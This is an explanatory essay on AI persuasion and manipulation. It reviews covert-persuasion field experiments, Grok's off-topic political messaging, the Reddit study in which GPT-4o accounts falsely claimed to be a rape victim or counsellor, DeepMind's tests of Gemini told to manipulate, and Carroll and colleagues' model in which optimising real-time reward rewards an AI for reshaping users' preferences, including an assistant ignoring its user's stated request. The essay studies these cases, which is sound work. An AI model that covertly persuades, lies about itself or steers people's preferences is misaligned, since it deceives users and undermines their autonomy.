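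The effect of a remark may also fade quickly. The covert instruction had an effect of 0.099 SD among people who had a conversation suited to a remark about UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had one in the seven days before it. Neither group was randomly selected, so the difference could have another cause.

The experiment provides no evidence that repetition made up for brevity. Participants in the top third by number of openings in their earlier conversations received an average of 1.87 arguments for the intended side, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. The difference was only about one argument over eight weeks, so it can't show what 20 or 50 arguments would do.

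Both of the platform's models could persuade people in a separate test with 1,000 online participants. A single conversation about UBI moved views by 0.56 SD with one model and 0.82 SD with the other.

In a side experiment run on the platform before the main one, researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. Compared with the balanced version, the one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD. The effect was still 0.101 SD three weeks later, but by nine weeks it was too small to distinguish from zero. So covert persuasion could have a noticeable effect, provided that people discussed the topic.

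Even then, the change was mostly in beliefs. Participants became less likely to agree that heavy social media use harms young people's mental health, or that scientists consider social media harmful. Their views on banning under-16s from social media, which are closer to preferences, did not detectably change.

### What users noticed

The covert chatbot was restrained, but on five-point scales the covert group still rated it about 0.12 points more biased than the control group did, and 0.13 points more likely to be trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that tried covert persuasion would risk losing customers.

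That risk is hard to judge from these results. The covert group trusted the chatbot as much as everyone else did and sent about as many messages, but they were paid to use it. A company might well accept a drop of 0.14 points in people's willingness to keep using its chatbot if it cared enough about the outcome, especially if users found it inconvenient to switch to a rival.

Cruder steering is much easier to spot. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated topics such as baseball or sinus treatments. The episode attracted ridicule, including a column in *The New York Times*. It shows how a chatbot can suddenly start giving a very large number of people the same political message, but it isn't evidence that the message persuaded them. Users had an obvious reason to be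 suspicious, because the message had nothing to do with their questions.

A company that wants to persuade more people can raise its subject more often or argue harder, but both make the attempt more obvious. Grok's behaviour and the covert chatbot's are near opposite ends of this trade-off. In the field experiment, participants rated the overt conversation 1.55 SD more likely to be a persuasion attempt than a neutral chat, about 12 times the difference for the covert chatbot.

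Velez and colleagues add that hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outside auditors could find it by regularly asking the same questions and looking for changes. This would work well for something like Grok. It might work less well for a system that gives different users different answers, as the one in the experiment did when it argued against each person's own view. An auditor with a new account might never see the answers a particular user gets.

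Auditors could also miss influence that builds up slowly. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, point out that most tests for manipulation cover a single session, while persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect. The field experiment ran for eight weeks, long enough to detect a slow shift, and found none, but someone may use an assistant for years.

### Could a company do better?

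Several features of the field experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than usual. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which views should be easy to change, paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, and altered the platform to encourage discussion of the economy. They expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a high-profile election.

Other features of the study may have made persuasion harder. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction mild, did not train the models to persuade, and gave the chatbot no biased sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only about four weeks before the persuasion began, whereas a company's customers may have relied on its product for years. Participants had also agreed to a consent form stating that the study might expose them to persuasive information.

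Better training alone would probably leave the covert effect small. The largest gain that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported from training a model to persuade was 51%, and the same improvement here would raise the covert effect from 0.034 SD to about 0.05 SD. A company would gain much more by getting people to discuss the subject at length, but that would be close to the overt conversation, which users easily recognised as persuasion.

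### Campaigns and the problem of attention

Campaigns and governments also have access to persuasive AI, and they have had little visible success with it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

Most of the money spent on AI persuasion presumably still goes on finding people who will listen, which supports the point about attention. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. A chatbot's time is very cheap, so if conversation were the main expense, the saving should be far larger than a quarter to a half.

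Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost badly. Polls had also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, the opposite of what Tadepalli would expect if the advertisements had worked. This evidence is weak, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. AI-generated advertisements also lack the back-and-forth that seems to make chatbots persuasive.

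Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more informative because they do involve conversations. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is two or three long conversations for every 1,000 voters targeted. Even if the chatbot had changed the mind of everyone who stayed that long, it would have moved at most about 0.3% of the targeted voters.

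Foreign influence operations have also struggled to reach an audience. OpenAI's first report on them covered five operations that had used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Tadepalli notes that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, also sees little evidence so far of malicious AI persuasion at scale, but warns that this may change. Investigators may be more likely to catch clumsy operations than skilful ones, so successful persuasion could be missing from the record.

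### Small effects on many people

A common reply is that small average effects matter when a system has many users. Velez and colleagues agree that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. If ten million people used a chatbot and then voted on UBI, a shift of 1 percentage point would change 100,000 votes, and would change the margin by 200,000 if those votes moved from one side to the other.

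A company's instruction to its chatbot can also push all of its users in the same direction at once. In an ordinary campaign, canvassers and advertisers work for both sides and partly cancel each other out, but a widely used chatbot might have no equally popular rival arguing the opposite.

The sum depends on a very uncertain estimate, though. The plausible range for the 1 pp effect is −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be several times larger or zero. The experiment also pushed supporters and opponents of UBI in opposite directions, whereas a company that wanted UBI to win would gain little from arguing with people who already planned to vote for it. And because the researchers chose an issue on which people didn't hold firm views, the estimate shouldn't be applied to a presidential race, in which most voters have a party.

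The argument from scale is therefore a good reason not to dismiss small effects, but it doesn't establish that an uncertain effect is a threat. It is strongest for close votes on unfamiliar questions, where voters have weaker prior opinions and a small shift could decide the result.

### When the user raises the subject

The covert chatbot's first difficulty was bringing universal basic income into the conversation. A chatbot promoting one company's mattresses doesn't have this difficulty when someone asks which mattress to buy, and it can spend the whole answer making its case without seeming odd.

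The evidence on shopping and personal advice suggests that this makes a large difference. In the book-choice experiment, a chatbot instructed to persuade more than doubled the share of people who picked a sponsored book. In the 28-day study of ChatGPT, people who could discuss anything they liked became more willing to confide in an AI, though nobody had told the system to promote itself. Neither study quite reflected ordinary use, because the researchers asked people to choose a book in the first and to chat every day in the second. The studies are better evidence of what can happen once a subject comes up than of how often it comes up.

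An experiment on Reddit came closer to natural conditions. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran accounts that used GPT-4o in r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of real users for changing people's minds. The model also freely made false claims, such as being a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

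Linch still estimates that current AI systems are between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships and winning attention. The Reddit result is compatible with this estimate because everyone who posts in the forum has asked strangers to change their mind, so the accounts did not have to win attention first.

Users can also bring up politics themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude, the company's AI model, from one week in September. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and only 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. By Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% touched on politics and more than 5% were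 about elections or voting. The share of conversations about elections or voting was therefore roughly ten times as high when people were deciding how to vote.

Most of these users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's data, found the same. But Anthropic also found that users asked for help deciding how to vote much more often in contests that get little attention, such as those over judges and ballot measures. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who asked ChatGPT for this kind of help.

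The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Rand, who has worked on several of the main studies of AI persuasion, used AI to help him choose candidates in a local school board election. He uploaded an hour-long video of a candidates' forum and asked the AI which candidates best matched his values. Friends who knew more about local politics agreed with his reasoning. Rand also warned that AI systems tend to mirror their users' biases.

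Persuasion is most likely to work in these contests, as field experiments on traditional campaigns found for ballot measures. Voters who know little about the candidates and ask a chatbot for help would therefore be among the easiest for a biased chatbot to persuade. Even if they ask only for facts, the chatbot can influence their decision by choosing which facts to include.

An AI with an opportunity to persuade someone may still fail. A shopper can read reviews or return the mattress, and someone asking about a relationship may also talk to a friend. People who bring up a subject may already have a strong view on it. Velez and colleagues argue that the people most likely to bring up politics are also likely to be the most engaged and the hardest to persuade. Someone choosing between two unfamiliar mattresses or judges seems less likely to have a strong view.

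### What conversation logs can show

Companies can study ordinary use from records of real conversations. Anthropic does this by having Claude read a sample of conversations and answer the same questions about each, such as whether the assistant ever disagreed with the user. Software then groups similar answers, so researchers can see patterns without reading people's chats.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, applied a similar method to 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to form false beliefs about the world, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. They called this disempowerment potential and rated it for each type as absent, mild, moderate or severe.

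Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers calculate that, at that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases.

The risk was much higher when people talked about their personal lives. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one type, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. This suggests that influence is a greater concern in personal advice than in most other chatbot uses. In some conversations, people repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent its suggestions almost word for word.

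The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as someone acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users who had sent Claude's messages later said things like "it wasn't me". They found no cases in which someone had clearly adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own.

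That last result offers little reassurance, because researchers usually can't detect such a change from a transcript. Claude's records don't include what people valued before they started typing, and someone whose values have changed may not notice or have any reason to mention it. People who regret taking a chatbot's advice may also never return to say so. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably too low.

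The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. By that measure, "mild" and "moderate" would count as close enough, but the headline figures depend on the boundary between them.

Logs are even weaker evidence of what caused a change, because they have no comparison group. When Claude reinforced false beliefs, it mostly did so by agreeing with what users already thought, and users often came back for more agreement. Some of them might have become just as convinced without Claude's agreement. Among conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also gave these conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average, which shows that they were pleased at the time but not whether they still would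 be a month later.

Randomised trials can establish causes, but as Mitchell and colleagues note, people drop out of long trials and may behave differently when they know researchers are recording them. Velez and colleagues combined random assignment with conversation logs and weekly surveys, and the same design could in principle test product recommendations or relationship advice. Shopping would be fairly easy to study this way, but secretly steering people who had asked whether to leave their partners would be much harder to justify. The personal decisions that matter most may therefore also have the least experimental evidence.

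## When is a change of preference manipulation?

A change of preference can be large and lasting without being objectionable. People influence one another's wants all the time. A teenager may start to like jeans covered in rhinestones because her friends wear them, and few people would say her friends have wronged her. If she buys a pair and enjoys wearing them, she also gets what she wanted. The same defence seems to apply to an AI system that changes what people want and then provides it, since it satisfies their new preferences.

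The forum essay on static and dynamic alignment distinguishes an AI's influence on someone's preferences from a friend's in two ways. The friend is just expressing an opinion, while the AI is trying to change the person for its own benefit. The AI may also be much more persuasive than any friend, and so harder to disagree with. Neither distinction is enough on its own to identify manipulation. Friends sometimes push their tastes on each other for selfish reasons, and an AI might recommend something purely for the user's good. A sound mathematical proof is also hard to resist, but nobody feels manipulated by one.

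Most accounts of manipulation focus on how a preference changed, because asking whether the new preference is better than the old one doesn't help much. The teenager would have laughed at the jeans a year ago and loves them now, so the answer depends on which version of her you ask. Four of these accounts are tested below on the friend's jeans and two other cases: the essay's AI, which urges someone to choose fruit over chocolate spread, and a chatbot that recommends a mattress without revealing that the manufacturer is paying for the recommendation.

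### Being able to stop the change

In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Nora Ammann calls a change in someone's values illegitimate if the person can't direct or correct it, or if something seriously impairs their ability to do so. She uses "legitimate" much as political philosophers do when discussing governments, to describe how something came about rather than whether the result is good.

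Her examples are about jazz. Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks going to concerts and listening carefully, and ends up loving it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both now love jazz, but only Daniel could have stopped at any point. Finley's case is harder to classify. A recommender system keeps showing Finley jazz videos until Finley becomes obsessed with jazz. Finley could have closed the app, but never set out to like jazz, and the app's design may have made it hard to stop watching.

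On this account, an AI can do harm without intending to manipulate. Ammann imagines an assistant that has to guess what its user wants to eat. It could guess more accurately if it narrowed her tastes until she always asked for a burger and fries. She would then have less say over her tastes, which would also be poorer. The workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* adds that AI systems should not prevent legitimate changes either, so an assistant that steered Daniel away from jazz clubs could also wrong him.

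One difficulty with requiring that people be able to stop a change is that they sometimes want one they can't stop. For example, a gambler might check into a clinic and ask the staff to ignore any later pleas to leave. A reader of Ammann's work compared such changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Ammann sees the appeal of this objection, but would rather exclude some good changes than give up the requirement. She could make an exception for changes that people commit to in advance, but her account would then partly depend on what people want to happen to their own preferences.

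### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The paper requires covertness because people can take into account influences they know about. A shopper who knows that a salesperson earns commission can discount the praise. If she learns about the commission only afterwards, she feels manipulated.

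This account covers lies, but also truthful tactics such as anchoring. Susser and colleagues consider it plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthy food at eye level, because this works without people noticing. They don't object to nutrition labels, which help people think. They see manipulation as a harm but not necessarily wrong overall, so the food placement might still be justified if it does enough good.

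The main objection is that some manipulation is open. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, gives two examples from other philosophers. In one, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In the other, a man keeps offering drinks to a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic, so that she will relapse and lose a promotion to him. He doesn't hide what he is doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who seem to manipulate openly have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed. That may be true of some guilt trips, but it isn't true of the man offering drinks.

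Klenk instead defines manipulation as influence by someone who is indifferent to whether their method helps the other person see good reasons. Klenk originally called this "careless" influence, but dropped the word in *Rethinking Manipulation* because it suggests laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care. The definition would cover some AI systems that say only true things. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model, for instance, picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive, whether or not that reply contained a good reason.

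Klenk also tries to avoid the question of whether an AI can intend anything, which makes definitions of manipulation that require intention hard to apply to AI. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes that manipulative influence has to be non-accidental, but does not have to be intended. A recommender's influence would be non-accidental if it could be explained by what the system optimises for.

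### Bypassing or corrupting reason

Another idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the philosopher Robert Noggle finds this definition too narrow if taken literally. It would include a subliminal message that made people buy Coke without thinking, if such messages worked. But it would leave out exaggeration, nagging, guilt trips and making people doubt their own judgment, because the people targeted are still thinking.

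A weaker version is that manipulation makes reasoning go wrong. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Noggle's 1996 account as the most influential. In that account, a manipulator tries to get someone to believe, want or feel something that the manipulator considers a mistake. Frightening people more than the danger warrants would count, even if done openly. But the father in Klenk's example sincerely thinks his daughter ought to feel guilty, so by his own standards he isn't leading her into a mistake. The account is also hard to apply to a chatbot, which may have no standards of its own about what people should feel.

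People who defend nudges often reply that some influence on reasoning is unavoidable. A surgeon has to give either an operation's 90% survival rate or its 10% death rate, or at least mention one first, and patients are more likely to agree to the operation if they hear about survival. Noggle compares this to a crowded train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other. That doesn't entitle a passenger to shove a job rival out of the door so that he misses his interview. Similarly, a chatbot has to mention some mattress first, but that is no excuse for choosing the order that sells the most expensive one.

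### What people want to want

Franklin and colleagues instead use people's preferences about their own preferences to distinguish permissible changes from manipulation. A person may have a prejudice and wish they didn't, which is a meta-preference. People also have preferences about how their preferences change. For example, someone might want to enjoy exercise but not want an app to shame them into it.

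They are especially wary of unconscious influence. They cite Colburn's argument that it interferes with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. Learning and deliberately working on one's own character don't have this problem.

Franklin and colleagues point out that a meta-preference is already involved in choosing to judge people's preferences by what they would want if they were calm, had all the facts and had plenty of time to think. Some people, for example, feel that their true preferences come out when they are emotional.

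This approach has the advantage of allowing for differences between people. One person may be glad of an AI that comments on their breakfast every morning, while another finds it unbearable. Its weakness is that preferences about change can also be changed. In Google DeepMind's five-day study of personalised chatbots, for instance, users became more accepting of people seeking friendship or care from a chatbot. If a system also made people more willing to let it shape their tastes, their approval would be poor evidence that it had treated them well. Someone then has to decide whether the earlier or the later approval counts, or whether, as some theorists propose, every version of the person must approve.

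### Where the accounts disagree

The table applies each account to the three cases.

| Account | Friend's jeans | AI urging fruit | Undisclosed sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to stop the change | Fine if she can go her own way | Fine if the user can ignore it | Objectionable, because users can't correct for a bias they don't know about |
| Hidden influence | Fine, since nobody is covertly exploiting her | Fine if it is open about its aim | Manipulative |
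| Corrupted reasoning | Fine unless her friends mislead or shame her | Fine unless it exaggerates | Manipulative if the secrecy or the claims mislead users |
| Preferences about change | Depends on whether she minds | Depends on whether the user wants the help | Objectionable to most people |

The accounts mostly agree on these simple versions, but they disagree when the details change. If the AI openly tells the user to choose fruit but greatly exaggerates the dangers of chocolate spread, it corrupts the user's reasoning, though its aim isn't hidden and the user can still have the chocolate. If it instead makes no false claims but quietly lists fruit first every morning because people tend to pick the first option, its influence is hidden, though the user has no false beliefs about either food. A user who had asked for help with eating better might be happy with both approaches.

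The sponsor case is also harder to judge. In the book-choice study, the chatbot that hid its intent described the unsponsored books more fairly than the openly persuasive one did, so it was worse on concealment but arguably better on reasoning. And if the chatbot changed only a buyer's beliefs about the mattresses, that can be manipulation without the change in values that concerns Ammann.

The accounts also differ on what makes manipulation bad. The main concern in the forum essay and in Susser and colleagues' work is the loss of autonomy. Klenk and Hancock reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. They argue that researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

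### Google DeepMind's evaluation

A buyer who sleeps well on the sponsored mattress may have suffered no harm apart from the secrecy. For cases like this, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's ability to reason. Manipulation always involves *process harm*, even when it fails, because it doesn't respect the person's ability to decide. It causes *outcome harm* only if it changes what the person believes or does in a way that is bad for them. The European Union's AI Act is mainly about outcomes, since it prohibits certain manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

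The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or said which of two food supplements they preferred. About a third then read cards with one-sided information. The rest had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them in a particular direction. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics on half of these people, and for the other half gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up.

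To measure the process, the researchers had another language model check Gemini's replies for eight tactics:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- blaming or disparaging another group
- casting doubt on other sources of information, such as the media
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

They did this only for the policy conversations. At least one manipulative tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when they had told the model to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they had given it only the goal of persuading. In a separate set of simulated conversations, these rates were 64.5% and 22.3%, and the rate was 1.9% when the model only had to help the user decide. This suggests that the goal of persuading someone is often enough to make a model use some manipulative tactics.

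The researchers recorded whether people's views changed and whether they acted on those views, for example by signing a petition or investing part of their bonus. The table shows how many of the people who had leaned against the side the cards or the AI favoured switched to it.

| Subject | Information cards | AI with a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
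| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when told to, but it changed hardly any more minds, and the difference could be due to chance. The results for petition signing were similar. The tactics may have added little to other things that made the model persuasive, such as the amount of information it gave. But telling the model to manipulate made it clearly more effective on health, and somewhat better at strengthening people's existing views on finance. The researchers didn't count tactics in those conversations, so it isn't known whether the tactics were responsible.

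People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it disparaged a group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for the number they tested. The model might, for instance, have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative tactics doesn't reliably predict how well they work, and that evaluators should measure both.

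The outcome measure has a more basic limitation, because it records change, not harm. The funds and supplements were fictitious, and someone who moved from a risky fund to a safe one wasn't obviously worse off. The comparison with cards also can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of having a conversation. An extra group that talked to an honest chatbot openly arguing for the same fund would have helped separate the two.

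The process measure depends on a judging model that had trouble with borderline cases. The model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it matched human raters only 57% of the time on a harder set. When experts labelled a small sample of the harder set, their agreement with the model was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is often unclear where a fair warning becomes an appeal to fear, so the 8.8% figure could be quite different with another judge. The measure also leaves out the fact that Gemini concealed its goal in both versions. On the hidden-influence account, this means that even a reply with none of the eight tactics could have been part of an attempt to manipulate.

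Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more willing to act on policy and health, although fewer of them became more convinced of what they already thought. But these comparisons include the people who read cards, so they don't show that Indians respond differently to AI in particular.

### Considered change or noise?

All of these accounts assume that a person's preferences have really changed. But people also give different answers at different times because they are tired, distracted or undecided. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) studies how often this happens with a serious moral question when nobody is trying to persuade them.

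The researchers asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including how long they had been waiting, how many children depended on them and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 choices, and the study lasted up to two weeks. The main analysis covers 404 people who completed between three and five sessions. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, so the researchers could check whether people stuck to their answers.

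On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They did so more often when the considerations were more evenly balanced than when nearly everything favoured one patient. So if someone answers a hard moral question differently a week after talking to a chatbot, the chatbot may not have caused the change.

A comparison group can show whether the chatbot caused the change, but not whether the person thought it through. In Keswani and colleagues' study, about half of the participants gave fairly steady answers and tended to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They might have been taking shortcuts as they got tired, or they might have worked out what really mattered to them. Their choices would look the same either way, but an AI that was supposed to follow their moral views should adopt the change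 only in the second case.

Another 153 people gave less steady answers and changed how much weight they put on each characteristic from one session to the next. Perhaps they hadn't made up their minds yet, or preferred to think about each pair of patients afresh. Some of the shift may not be real, because the researchers estimated the weights from only 60 choices per session, and such estimates would vary a little even for someone whose weights stayed the same. AI models trained on people's choices were wrong more often about this group than about the steadiest one, by 5 to 16 percentage points depending on the model.

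The study was about hypothetical patients and lasted only days. Most of the 1,410 people who started it didn't complete enough valid sessions to be included. Changes over several years might be easier to interpret, or they might have more possible causes.

Keswani and colleagues suggest asking people to explain their choices. That would help, but people in the choice-blindness experiments gave fluent explanations for choices they had never made. To judge whether a change of preference was legitimate, investigators would also need a record of how it happened, including what an AI system told the person and what it left out.

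## Why would an AI that follows current preferences try to change them?

An AI system scored on how satisfied people are has an incentive to make them easier to satisfy, if that raises its score more than giving them what they already want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. His main example was the software that picks posts for social media users and learns to maximise clicks. It can get more clicks by learning what each person likes to click on, but also by making people more predictable, and Russell argued that people with extreme political views are easier to predict. He thought the software was already changing people in this way, with terrible political results. That claim goes much further than the argument about incentives, because changing someone's preferences is hard and a system may gain far more from finding out what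 they already like.

A system can have this kind of reason only if it can change people's preferences. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines an instrumental goal as a means of obtaining reward. Under that definition, a system can't have an instrumental goal of influencing something it has no power to influence.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argued in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that training a recommender to plan over a long period gives it a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) gave the argument a more general mathematical form in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their introductory example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food.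 The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so it ignores her original request and supports her when she orders fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her when she made the original request.

### A model in which preferences can change

Researchers often model an AI system's choices over time as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action that may change the state of the world, and a reward function scores the step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score. The reward function normally stays the same throughout. If it represents what a person wants, then in the model, that person never changes their mind.

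Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. Their version, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible states of the person
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), the probability that the world and the person will be in particular states at the next step, given their states now and the system's action
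- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), the score that a person in state θ gives to a step

The person's state, θ, includes anything that affects how they score a step, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Kanwal and Tran's model keeps beliefs separate, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers can do this in practice. For example, someone who has just eaten breakfast will turn down a second one, and a system that learns from their behaviour may infer that they have stopped liking breakfast. Because θ includes beliefs, the argument is easier to connect with the experiments on persuasion, in which AI systems seem to have changed what people believe more than what they want. A system can raise its score by changing either, as long as people then react more favourably to its actions.

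Judging whether a system influenced someone requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with a policy of doing nothing. People's preferences change even without AI, so under that policy they may develop in various ways, each with some probability. A policy influences a person if it alters those probabilities. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that achieves the highest expected score influences the person. By this definition, there is no incentive if even one of the best policies leaves the probabilities unchanged.

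This definition of influence is very broad and doesn't depend on whether the influence is manipulative. It covers both a tutor that gets a child to enjoy algebra and an assistant that stops someone from changing their mind. "Incentive" is also broader than it sounds, because it includes side effects. Suppose developers reward a system only for acting as randomly as possible. If random actions happen to change users' preferences, the system has an influence incentive even though, unlike in Alice's case, changing them doesn't raise its score.

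For some products, doing nothing is also hard to define. A news feed has to show something, and whatever it shows may affect the reader. In one recommender example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The model leaves open which version of a person should score each step. One natural answer is the person as they are at that moment. The Alice of today scores today's lunch, and the Alice of next month scores next month's. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward:

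real-time reward = the sum, from t = 0 to H − 1, of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

H is the horizon, the number of steps that count towards the total. The small t on θ means that the scorer can change from one step to the next.

Many recommenders have an objective close to this one. Developers train some of them by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to high reward. The reward is usually some form of engagement, such as clicks, and each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. A developer could similarly have users rate every reply from a chatbot and train it to maximise the total rating over a conversation, though as far as Carroll and colleagues knew in 2024, this was not common practice.

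An example about an imaginary man called Bob shows what can go wrong. At each step, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or do nothing, in which case he is in his original state at the next step. The table shows how Bob scores each action.

| Bob's current state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
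| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while the other Bob always wants to see them, even if he stopped believing them, so no policy is best by both standards.

Suppose the system shows Bob conspiracy theories at every step. He is still his original self when he scores the first step, so it earns −100. Each of the other H − 1 steps earns 100, because by then he is a conspiracy theorist:

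−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

Doing nothing earns 10 at every step, or 10H in total.

| Steps that count (H) | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the best policy under real-time reward is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way. The original Bob would have given the same ten steps a total reward of −1,000.

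The system could change Bob without having a separate goal of doing so. His reactions are part of the environment that determines its score. If it learns which sequences of actions lead to high total scores, it may learn one that changes him.

Bob is extraordinarily impressionable in this example, since a single step converts him completely. A whole conversation with Costello and colleagues' chatbots only made people somewhat more inclined to believe a conspiracy theory. But making Bob more resistant might only delay the result. Suppose each attempt has a one in ten chance of converting him, and he stays converted while the conspiracy theories keep coming. Showing them at every step then earns more on average than doing nothing if the system's horizon is at least 20 steps. If a step is one day's use of an app, that is less than three weeks. The incentive to convert him disappears only if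 he is so resistant that the system can't expect to recover its losses within the horizon.

### Is it wrong to maximise the total?

A defender of real-time reward could accept this calculation but deny that it reveals a problem. If the numbers measure how good each moment is for Bob, he is much better off as a conspiracy theorist. And if the original Bob hates the idea of becoming one so much, he should give the first step a score lower than −100.

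Carroll and colleagues reply that this would start a contest between the two Bobs. If the original Bob scored the first step at −1,000, say, he would be safe over a horizon of up to 12 steps, but at 13 the system would again do better by converting him. He would have to keep lowering his score as the horizon grew, and the conspiracy theorist Bob could keep raising his own scores in response, without end.

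They also question whether scores from different versions of a person can be added together at all. In another of their examples, a person has two possible states. In the first, the person scores doing nothing at 5 and an influencing action at 0. In the second, the scores are 25 and 20. In both states, the person would rather the system did nothing. However, the influencing action puts them in the second state for the next step, where every score is 20 points higher. Real-time reward therefore favours influencing the person, because doing so at every step except the last earns 185 over ten steps, while doing nothing earns 50.

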